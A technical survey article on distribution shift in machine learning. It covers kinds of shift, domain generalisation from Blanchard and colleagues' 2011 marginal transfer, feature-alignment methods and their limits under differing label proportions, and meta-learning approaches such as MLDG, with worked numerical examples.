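# Domain generalisation and adaptive risk minimisation as responses to distribution shift

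## Distribution shift and three ways to respond to it

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is common. For example, a model trained on tissue slides from some hospitals may be used at another hospital, or a handwriting recognition model may get a new user who writes unlike anyone in its training data. Accuracy often falls, sometimes badly, and the model's confidence may not fall with it.

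Researchers call each source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a user, a domain. Each domain has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Domain generalisation aims to train a model on some domains so that it works on others whose data was not used in training. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) trains a model to adjust itself to a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that look unlike the training data but does not improve the predictions on them.

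### Ordinary training and what it assumes

In supervised learning the training data are pairs, an input $x$ (say, a photograph) and a label $y$ (say, "dog"). A model $f$ maps inputs to labels, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a cost on each prediction; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution $P$ from which the pairs come:

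$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has $P$, only $n$ examples from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, puts the average over the examples in place of the risk and picks the model that makes it smallest:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

When the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them without using the domain labels. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines the pooled objective so that every domain has equal weight, however many examples it supplied.

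The substitution is sound if training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The average over the examples then approaches the risk as $n$ grows, provided the family of possible models is not too flexible for the amount of data. If the test examples come from another distribution $Q$, this guarantee no longer holds. More data from $P$ gives a better estimate of $R_P(f)$ but may provide no information about $R_Q(f)$. The usual check on a test set from the same source as the training set does not help, because it also measures $R_P(f)$.

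Research on object recognition showed how large the gap can be. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took six collections of photographs that all contained people and cars. For each object, they trained a standard classifier on each collection, using 500 images that showed the object and 2,000 that did not, then tested every classifier on every collection. The person classifier trained on Caltech101, a collection of neatly framed objects, scored 99.6% on Caltech101 and 11.8% on LabelMe, a collection of cluttered scenes.

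Both numbers are average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks images with a person above images without one, although the survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeats them as accuracies. The test set has 50 images with a person among 1,050, so a random ranking would score about 5%. LabelMe is also hard, since even a classifier trained on it reached only 26.6%. The drop from 26.6% to 11.8% is therefore a fairer measure of the harm done by training on the wrong collection, and much of the remaining gap between the two numbers reflects how easy the Caltech101 pictures are.

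The averages over all six collections show a similar but less dramatic drop. Car classifiers went from 53.4% on their own collection to 27.5% on the others, and person classifiers from 43.7% to 23.4%. The exceptions included the person classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet, which did better on average on the other collections, again because Caltech101 and one other collection were so easy. Performance generally dropped even though most of the collections came from the Internet and had the same apparent purpose. Torralba and Efros suspected that the causes were the choice of pictures, the habits of photographers, disagreements over what to call things, and the choice of images to represent "not a car". Caltech101 tended to show cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet tended to include racing cars. A simple classifier could identify which of twelve collections an image came from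 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

The classifiers of 2011 relied on hand-designed image features and are long obsolete. But Zhou and colleagues report that deep networks also lose much of their accuracy on data from a new source, even when the process that generates the data changes only slightly.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and most of the standard terms for distribution shift are defined by which factor changes and which stays the same.

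Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians. The model can fail anyway because training fitted it to daytime images, and at night it has to extrapolate.

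Label shift is the reverse: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that learns in August to diagnose pneumonia from the past year's chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it, so any given cough or shadow is now stronger evidence of it, and a model with the August base rate built in will miss borderline cases. Lipton and colleagues showed that unlabelled data are enough to repair this. Write $\hat y$ for the model's output. Since $p(\hat y\mid y)$ does not change either,

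$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

and the only unknown is $q(y)$, the new rate of each label. Suppose, to put made-up numbers on it, that the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. It then flags 0.1% of patients when 0.1% are ill, as it did in training. If it flags 5% in January, the true rate $q$ solves $0.6q + 0.0004(1-q) = 0.05$, which gives about 8.3%. The method needs every label that turns up in use to have occurred in training, and a model whose outputs tell the labels apart.

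In posterior drift, the probability of a label given the same input differs between domains. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who read the same sentence and disagree over whether it is offensive. If each annotator is a domain, no function of the sentence alone can be right for all of them. Many papers call this concept shift, including *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that might count as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, but only through the base rates, so unlabelled data are enough to correct it, whereas they are not enough to correct posterior drift in general.

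Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose true class was not among the training classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that encounters a bicycle but has no class for bicycles. Every label the model can output for such an input is wrong, so the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes the view that the model should not make a prediction.

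The remaining kind of shift is subpopulation shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. If the training data are a mixture of groups, $\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)$, the test data are a mixture of the same groups with different weights, $\sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes a set of online comments in which the groups are demographics, some of them a small minority of the training data. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the comments from the majority and 50% of those from a minority that makes up 5% of the data. Its average accuracy is just under 93%, but this falls to 72.5% if the two groups become equally common. Researchers therefore often report worst-case accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

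*Change is Hard* (2023) also includes spurious correlations here, meaning features that predict the label in the training domains but not in others. Torralba and Efros gave boats as an example. Almost every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier can score well by detecting water but then fail on a photograph of a boat on a trailer.

Real shifts usually combine several types. A new hospital may have a different scanner (covariate shift), sicker patients (label shift) and doctors with different diagnostic conventions (posterior drift).

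### Holding up, adapting, flagging

One response is to train a robust model on data from many domains, favouring what works in all of them, and then keep the model fixed. Another is to let the model adapt during use, using unlabelled inputs from the new domain. A third is to use a detector to flag unfamiliar inputs so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can handle them.

Which response can succeed depends on the shift. All three could work for the camera at night, but flagging is the least attractive because the car would hand over control every evening. For the bicycle, flagging is the only sound choice, at least until someone adds a class for bicycles. When annotators disagree, a fixed classifier cannot match all of them, however well it is trained, and a detector has little to detect because the sentence itself is ordinary. Adaptation may work if a person's other sentences carry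 some information about how that person judges.

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) notes that if a domain's inputs vary independently of its labelling rule, a model cannot use the inputs to infer the rule. In many problems, however, the two are related. The paper's example is a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". The character alone doesn't settle which it is, and the training data favour "2". But if the same user's page contains several 2s without loops, "a" becomes the better reading, and a model can infer this without any labels from that user.

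The research settings differ mainly in what information they allow, and when.

| Setting | Receives in training | Receives in use | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | Labelled examples, pooled | One input | A label |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from one or more domains, none from the test domain | Usually one input | A label |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples from a source domain, plus examples (usually unlabelled) from the domain of use | One input from that domain | A label |
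| Test-time adaptation | Labelled examples, with no need to know their domains; often the starting point is an existing model | A batch or stream of unlabelled inputs | Labels from the adjusted model |
| ARM | Labelled examples, sorted by domain | A batch of unlabelled inputs from one domain | Labels from the adjusted model |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Examples of the familiar distribution | One input | A score for unfamiliarity, and a flag if the score passes a threshold |

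Domain adaptation, the oldest remedy in the table, trains a model for a specific test distribution. Under covariate shift, one can weight each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, an idea that Lipton and colleagues trace to Shimodaira in 2000. If night images make up 10% of the training data but half of the images the camera will take once deployed, each night image counts five times and each day image a little over half. Adaptation needs data from the test distribution before training ends. Zhou and colleagues object that such data are often unavailable; for example, a hospital cannot collect each new patient's measurements in advance. Another survey, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), uses this requirement to separate the two fields, and defines domain generalisation as minimising the expected loss on a test domain that cannot be accessed during training.

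The row for domain generalisation includes the word "usually" because the first formulation, from 2011, let the predictor use the distribution of the new domain's inputs as well as the single input. According to Zhu and colleagues, most later work dropped this. ARM brings it back in another form. An account from the Stanford AI Lab describes ARM as combining the assumptions of domain generalisation and test-time adaptation. Work on domain generalisation used the division of training data into domains but generally did not adapt the model in use, while work on test-time adaptation used the batch of new inputs but put little emphasis on training. During training, ARM has the model practise adapting to one training domain after another.

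### Why safety researchers took the problem up

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional change as one of five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They were concerned about systems that make mistakes with high confidence. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones, yet were often highly confident in the wrong transcription. Some of the team had seen this in their own systems. A medical classifier with the same fault would not flag its mistakes for human review. Their running example was a cleaning robot. If it had learned to clean on factory floors, it might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or wash a pet it found there with soap.

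Amodei and colleagues wanted a model on a new distribution to often perform well, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), the Google post that announced the work, similarly says that a system should recognise an environment very different from its training environment and behave robustly in it. These two abilities are separate, since, as Amodei and colleagues observed, a method might correctly estimate a very high error rate on data so strange that no accurate prediction is possible.

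The 2016 paper raises doubts about the remedies then available. Weighting examples works only if the old and new distributions are close, because otherwise a few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes useless. The assumption of covariate shift cannot be tested in use, since it concerns the labels of the new domain, which are missing. If the assumption is false, the system can fail silently. Detectors have a similar problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which builds on the 2016 paper, observes that $p(x)$ can stay the same while the relation between inputs and labels changes, so familiar-looking inputs don't prove that conditions are familiar. It also distinguishes robustness from having the right objective, since the robot with the chemicals may be trying to clean the office, as its owner wished.

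One approach Amodei and colleagues listed was to train a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that if it works on all of them, it will also work on a new one. One of the researchers had found this to be true in speech recognition. The group wanted such models to be stress-tested on distributions substantially different from any in the training set.

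## From 2011: Defining domain generalisation and aligning features across domains

### A new patient every time

A flow cytometer measures the cells of a blood sample one at a time and records several physical and chemical attributes for each. To diagnose leukaemia from this data, for example, pathologists first have to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells. Experts do this by hand, drawing lines or polygons on a series of scatter plots to exclude the other cells. A modern clinical laboratory handles dozens of cases a day, so automating this work would help.

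*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) introduced the problem now called domain generalisation, using the example of classifying patients' cells. A laboratory has records of past patients whose cells an expert has labelled. Some trends hold for all of these patients, such as lymphocytes scoring low on the attribute side-scatter and high on CD45. But the distribution of cells varies between patients for biological and technical reasons, so a boundary between cell types that suits past patients may be in the wrong place for the next one. The laboratory has no labels for the next patient, but it does have tens of thousands of that patient's unlabelled cells.

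Each patient is a domain, with its own distribution $P$. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the domains are themselves random draws from a distribution $\mu$, which is a distribution over distributions. To produce the training data, nature draws $N$ domains from $\mu$ and then draws labelled examples from each. The test domain is one more draw from $\mu$, with its labels hidden. The predictor $f(x, P_X)$ receives the single input $x$ and also $P_X$, the distribution of the domain's inputs. Its risk is an average over domains as well as over examples:

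$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x,P_X),\,y)]$$

$P_X$ is unknown in practice, so the predictor gets the unlabelled sample from the domain instead. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), which gives the full account of the theory, calls the approach marginal transfer learning because all the information about a new domain comes from the marginal distribution of its inputs.

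The error bound in the 2011 paper has one part that shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and another that shrinks only as the number of domains $N$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With data from only three patients, collecting a million cells from each would not reduce the second part. The guarantee is also an average over $\mu$, so it does not cover a laboratory whose instrument is unlike any that $\mu$ could have produced.

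The 2011 method used kernels, functions that score how similar two things are. Its kernel multiplies a score for the cells by a score for the patients:

$$k\big((x,P_X),(x',P'_X)\big) = k_X(x,x')\;k_P(P_X,P'_X)$$

The prediction for a new cell is a weighted vote of the labelled training cells. A training cell gets more weight if it resembles the new cell, and if its patient's cells as a whole resemble the new patient's. Setting $k_P$ to 1 for every pair of patients removes the effect of patient similarity and reduces the method to ordinary training on the pooled data.

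Blanchard and colleagues had data from 35 patients and trained on 1,000 cells from each of ten. On the other 25 patients, their method, marginal transfer, misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for pooling the patients' data. When they instead held out each patient in turn and used 5,000 cells per patient, the errors were 1.67% and 1.71%, and marginal transfer did better on 26 of the 35 patients. The advantage seems real but is tiny. A single decision boundary already works well for this task, which leaves little room for improvement.

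### When the inputs reveal the labelling rule

Lemma 9 of the 2021 paper gives a condition under which a marginal-transfer predictor is as good in each domain as a classifier made specially for that domain. Let $f^*$ be the predictor that minimises $\mathcal{E}(f)$. Suppose there is a fixed function $F$ such that $P(Y\mid X) = F(P_X)$ for every domain that $\mu$ can produce, apart from a set of probability zero. In words, the distribution of a domain's inputs determines its labelling rule. Then for almost every domain $P$,

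$$R_P\big(f^*(\cdot,P_X)\big) = \min_{g} R_P(g)$$

where $g$ can be any function of $x$. The right-hand side is the lowest risk possible in that domain, even for someone with unlimited labelled data from it.

The proof starts from the condition, under which each $P_X$ goes with only one labelling rule. The best classifier for a domain then depends on $P_X$ alone, so a predictor that takes $P_X$ as an input can apply the best classifier in every domain. Without the condition, the average risk of $f^*$ is at least the average of the domains' minimum risks, and typically higher. The lemma concerns the ideal predictor, but Blanchard and colleagues also proved that their kernel method approaches the ideal as the numbers of domains and examples grow, whatever $\mu$ is.

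A made-up version of the blood-cell task illustrates the condition. Suppose a single attribute separates lymphocytes from other cells, and each patient's readings are shifted by a different constant. In one patient, the other cells cluster around 2 and the lymphocytes around 6, so the border is at 4. In a second patient, both clusters are 2 units higher, so the border is at 6. A cell that reads 5 is a lymphocyte in the first patient but not in the second. No function of the reading alone can label this cell correctly for both patients, but a plot of all of a patient's cells shows the two clusters and the border between them. Zhang and colleagues, whose adaptive risk minimisation is a later form of marginal transfer, restate the condition as a requirement that an expert who knows only the distribution of a domain's inputs be able to label them correctly.

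The condition fails if two domains have the same inputs and different labels. For example, annotators who disagree over what is offensive may each receive a random sample of the same sentences. $P_X$ is then the same for every annotator, so $f(x,P_X)$ gives a sentence the same label regardless of who is annotating it. Zhang and colleagues mention standard tests of few-shot learning, in which a model learns new classes from a few labelled examples. Two tasks can contain the same images with the class numbers shuffled, and only labels can show which number goes with which class. Blanchard and colleagues observed in 2021 that, at worst, marginal transfer does no better than pooling.

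Marginal transfer can also satisfy the lemma and still be pointless. Under covariate shift the condition holds trivially, but an ordinary classifier could learn the shared labelling rule without $P_X$. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out what it takes for a batch $S$ of unlabelled inputs to improve the prediction for an input $X$ from the same domain $E$. They proved that two conditions are necessary:

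$$I(E;S\mid X) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E\mid X) > 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if the two variables are independent. So the batch must add information about the domain that the single input lacks, and the domain must still help predict the label once the input is known. If the batch identifies the domain exactly, these two conditions together are also sufficient.

Their example is a classifier of magnetic-resonance images from several brands of scanner. The right diagnosis for an image may depend on the brand, but if the edge of each image reveals the brand, a batch adds nothing. One can check both conditions on the training domains by training models with and without the extra information and comparing their accuracy. The check is imperfect because a poorly fitting model may fail to use a helpful batch, or may gain from a batch that would be useless to a better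 model.

### Making domains look alike

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf took up the same blood-cell task in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), which, according to Blanchard and colleagues, coined the term "domain generalization". Blanchard and colleagues had allowed the labelling rule to differ between patients, but Muandet and colleagues considered it largely stable, reasoning that a cell's type is a stable function of its chemical attributes. They assumed that $P(Y\mid X)$ either stays the same or varies smoothly with $P_X$.

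They argued that different inputs can cause trouble even when the rule is stable, because the model is usually too simple to capture the rule exactly and its best approximation depends on where the data lie. For instance, the best straight line through the curve $y=x^2$ has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. One remedy is to transform the inputs so that all the domains occupy the same region.

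Their algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, looks for a transformation that reduces the differences between the domains' input distributions while keeping the information that predicts the label. To measure the differences, it represents each distribution $P$ by its kernel mean $m_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$, a point in a space with many, often infinitely many, dimensions. Muandet and colleagues then compute the variance of these points:

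$$\mathbb{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert m_{P_i} - \bar m\rVert^2$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the $N$ points. With a suitable kernel, the variance is zero only if all the distributions are identical. The resulting classifier needs no retraining for a new patient, which was their main complaint about domain adaptation. Alignment and marginal transfer are also compatible, and Muandet and colleagues used the two together.

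For two domains, this variance is a quarter of a better-known quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert m_P - m_Q\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

with $x,x'$ drawn from $P$ and $z,z'$ from $Q$. It compares the average similarity of two inputs from the same domain with that of two inputs from different domains. If the domains are identical, the terms cancel.

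Neural networks made it possible to learn the aligned features and the classifier together. The network computes features $\phi(x)$, a classifier $h$ turns them into a label, and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for domains whose features differ:

$$\min_{\phi,h}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} R_{P_i}(h\circ\phi) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i<j} D\big(\phi(P_i),\phi(P_j)\big)$$

$\phi(P_i)$ is the distribution of features in domain $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much alignment counts relative to accuracy. MMD is one choice for the discrepancy $D$. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, is a simpler one. As used in domain generalisation, it compares only the average feature vectors $a$ and the covariance matrices $C$:

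$$D_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2 + \lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. CORAL therefore misses differences in shape. A feature that is always either $-1$ or $+1$, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, so its CORAL penalty is zero. MMD with a Gaussian kernel can tell the two apart.

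Domain-adversarial training replaces the formula for $D$ with a second classifier. In the method of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$ feeds a label predictor and also a domain classifier, which learns to identify the domain that an input came from. Training changes the features so that the label predictor's loss $\mathcal{L}_y$ goes down and the domain classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ goes up. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

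$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial\theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ trains the feature extractor to make features from different domains harder to tell apart. With a plus sign, the features would grow more distinct across domains, since that would help the domain classifier. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements the minus sign with a gradient-reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The domain classifier itself still receives ordinary gradients and keeps improving, so the feature extractor has to keep changing the features to make the domains hard to distinguish.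 The rest of training is standard, and the layer is easy to add to an existing network.

Ganin and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The test domain was the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the original points accurately but made mistakes on the rotated ones, whereas the domain-adversarial network classified both correctly. Training used unlabelled inputs from the test domain, as in the rest of their work. To use the method for domain generalisation, one trains the domain classifier to distinguish the training domains from each other. Zhang and colleagues report that methods for domain generalisation have largely focused on invariant features of this kind. However, controlled comparisons later found ordinary training competitive with these methods.

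### A bound for a known target

Domain-adversarial training came out of a theorem about domain adaptation that Ben-David and colleagues proved in several versions from 2006 onwards. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source domain, which has labels, and in the target domain, which has none. For every $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, and leaving out a term for the limited number of examples,

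$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \beta, \qquad \beta = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how different the inputs of the two domains are for the purposes of the classifier family $\mathcal{H}$. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. If $d$ is small, classifiers that mostly agree on the source also mostly agree on the target, so a classifier that is close to a good one on the source will be close to it on the target too. The remaining term, $\beta$, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. If it is large, no classifier in the family is good at both.

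Researchers can estimate $\epsilon_S$ from labelled source data, and the divergence from unlabelled inputs alone. In practice, they train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate is $e$, then $2(1-2e)$ estimates a closely related divergence. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. Features that prevent a classifier from telling the domains apart are therefore appealing, because they reduce the divergence while ordinary training reduces the source error.

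The inequality still holds for an unseen domain, but nobody can evaluate its right-hand side or train a model to reduce it, because the divergence depends on the target's inputs, which are not available during training in domain generalisation. Aligning the features of three hospitals makes those three similar to each other, but it may do nothing for a fourth whose scanner leaves a tint that the network has not learned to remove. The argument still works if one assumes, without having seen any data from the new domain, that its features are distributed like a mixture of the training domains' features, because a mixture cannot be further from the training domains than they are from each other.

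$\beta$ can't be calculated from the target's inputs alone, because it also depends on the target's labels. Many papers assumed it was small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, pointed out that alignment can make it large. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, with the label 1 above $-\tfrac12$. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A classifier that answers 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\beta=0$.

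Now let the features be $x+1$ in the source and $x-1$ in the target. The features in both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they can't be used to tell the domains apart. But values above 1/2 have the label 1 in the source, while values below 1/2 have it in the target. Any classifier that uses this feature is wrong about each value in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input.

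### When alignment does harm

That example depends on an unlucky transformation, and a different one would have aligned the domains correctly. But if the label proportions differ between domains, no perfect alignment is safe. Suppose 10% of patients in hospital A and 50% in hospital B have a disease, and a feature equals 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. A classifier that uses this feature makes no mistakes in either hospital.

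But the feature is not aligned, since it equals 1 for 10% of patients in A and 50% in B. A domain classifier could use it to better guess which hospital a patient came from, so the penalty pushes the network to change it. Once the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them flags the same share $p$ of patients in both. Its error rate is then at least $|p-0.1|$ in A and at least $|0.5-p|$ in B, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. If the classifier flags 10% of patients, it can be perfect in A but misses at least four out of five ill patients in B. If it flags 30%, it is wrong about at least a fifth of the patients in each hospital.

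Zhao and colleagues proved a general version, for any method that learns features and then applies one classifier to them. If $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1, then

$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2$$

whenever the labels differ by at least as much as the features do. For the two hospitals with perfectly aligned features, the right-hand side is about 0.07. That is much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues say themselves that their bound is not always tight. Still, it applies to features of any kind, and it rules out the hope that a cleverer network could have both perfect alignment and perfect accuracy when label proportions differ.

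They also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits with different label proportions. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the target domain rose in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell. Accuracy on the source training data kept rising, so it would not have revealed the decline. The result fits the theory, although differences in label proportions may not be the only cause of the decline.

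The harm is easier to notice in domain generalisation, at least among the training domains. If hospital B is an unlabelled target, training can produce a model that makes no errors on hospital A and all its errors on B, where nobody can count them. If both hospitals supply labels, the errors raise the training loss, so training will lead to them only if $\lambda$, the weight on alignment, is large. Someone has to choose $\lambda$ without data from the hospital where the model will be used.

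The usual reply is class-conditional alignment, which compares the domains one class at a time. The penalty becomes

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{i<j} D\big(\phi(P_i\mid y),\,\phi(P_j\mid y)\big)$$

so it matches the features of ill patients in A with those of ill patients in B, and healthy patients with healthy patients. The perfect feature from the example now incurs no penalty at all, because it is 1 for every ill patient in both hospitals, and it no longer matters how many ill patients each hospital has. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a related objection to domain-adversarial training, that a single domain classifier aligns the overall distributions but makes no use of the separate clusters inside them. Domain generalisation is well placed to follow this advice, since all the training domains have labels. Domain adaptation has to guess the labels of the target domain first,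 and wrong guesses can align the wrong classes.

Class-conditional alignment still leaves a problem if the classes overlap. Suppose the best available feature is a finding present in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both hospitals, so it is perfectly aligned within each class. In hospital A, where 10% of patients are ill, a patient with the finding has a 25% chance of being ill. In hospital B, where 50% are ill, the chance is 75%. The better guess for a patient with the finding is "healthy" in hospital A and "ill" in hospital B, so a fixed classifier that sees only the finding must make more errors than necessary in one of them.

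Data from the unlabelled patients contain the missing information. The finding is present in 24% of all patients in A and 40% in B, and Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift converts each percentage into a disease rate. So $P_X$ determines $P(Y\mid X)$, as Lemma 9 requires, and a predictor with access to $P_X$ could make the best guess in both hospitals. Aligning the overall distributions would have removed the difference that such a predictor needs.

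## From 2017: Simulating new domains during training

Aligned features help on a new domain only if the new domain differs from the training domains in the same ways that those domains differ from each other. From 2017, researchers also tried exposing models to artificial shifts during training. Some methods hold back one of the training domains and treat it as new. Others alter the training images to imitate domains for which there is no data.

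### The families of methods

Zhou and colleagues released a survey of domain generalisation in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They describe it as the first comprehensive review of the field. It covers a decade of work on object recognition, speech, medical scans, reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) and other tasks.

Zhou and colleagues sort the methods into families and record which ones need domain labels, meaning a note of which domain each training example came from. Hospitals can easily supply such labels, but they are hard even to define for photographs gathered from the web. Methods that don't need them can also train on a single domain. Leaving out a separate group for reinforcement learning, the families are:

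| Family | What it does in training | Needs domain labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes features from different domains look alike | Yes |
| Meta-learning | Treats some of the training domains as new | Yes |
| Data augmentation | Alters inputs or features to imitate new domains | Some methods |
| Ensembles | Combines several models, or several versions of one model | Most methods, but not weight averaging |
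| Self-supervised learning | Adds a task that needs no human labels, such as reassembling a cut-up image | No |
| Disentangled representations | Separates domain-specific features from shared ones | Yes |
| Regularisation | Suppresses features that the model relies on too heavily, such as local texture | No |

They concluded that the problem was "far from being solved". Few methods did without domain labels, and those that did could not match the performance of methods that used them. The benchmarks tested only a narrow kind of shift.

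### Testing each update on a held-out domain

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, were the first to apply meta-learning to domain generalisation. Their method, MLDG, builds on MAML, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few steps from a few labelled examples. MLDG replaces the tasks with domains. If the training domains are photographs, cartoons and paintings, one iteration might go as follows:

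1. Set the paintings aside. Compute the loss $F(\Theta)$ of the current parameters $\Theta$ on the photographs and cartoons.
2. Take a trial step that reduces this loss, $\Theta' = \Theta - \alpha\nabla F(\Theta)$.
3. Compute the loss $G(\Theta')$ of the updated model on the paintings.
4. Return to $\Theta$ and take the real step, which reduces both losses together.

Over many iterations with different splits, this minimises

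$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G\big(\Theta - \alpha\nabla F(\Theta)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the held-out domains. For a small $\alpha$, Li and colleagues show that the objective is approximately

$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G(\Theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\Theta)\cdot\nabla G(\Theta)$$

The first two terms are ordinary training on all the domains. The third favours parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that lowers the loss on photographs and cartoons also lowers it on paintings. In a model with two parameters, for example, gradients of $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$ have a dot product of 3, and the trial step lowers the loss on paintings by about $3\alpha$. If the gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the dot product is $-3$ and the step raises that loss by about $3\alpha$. The third term is zero wherever either gradient is zero, so it mainly affects which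 of many good solutions the training reaches.

The trial step happens only in training, and the trained model handles inputs from a new domain without any update. This is the main difference from MAML, whose trial steps simulate the fine-tuning that the model will undergo in use. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020), a later paper by the same group, also distinguishes meta-learning for fast adaptation from training for a domain where the model cannot adapt. Its method trains on a sequence of domains and scores each update by its effect on all the later ones. Adaptive risk minimisation later reintroduced adaptation at test time, using unlabelled inputs.

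Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. As is usual, they trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. Average accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training on the pooled data and 69.2% for the best earlier method. More than half of the gain over pooling came from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%.

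Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the trial step and leaves a plain sum of losses. Accuracy was then 67.9%, which suggests that most of the gain came from scoring the model after the trial step.

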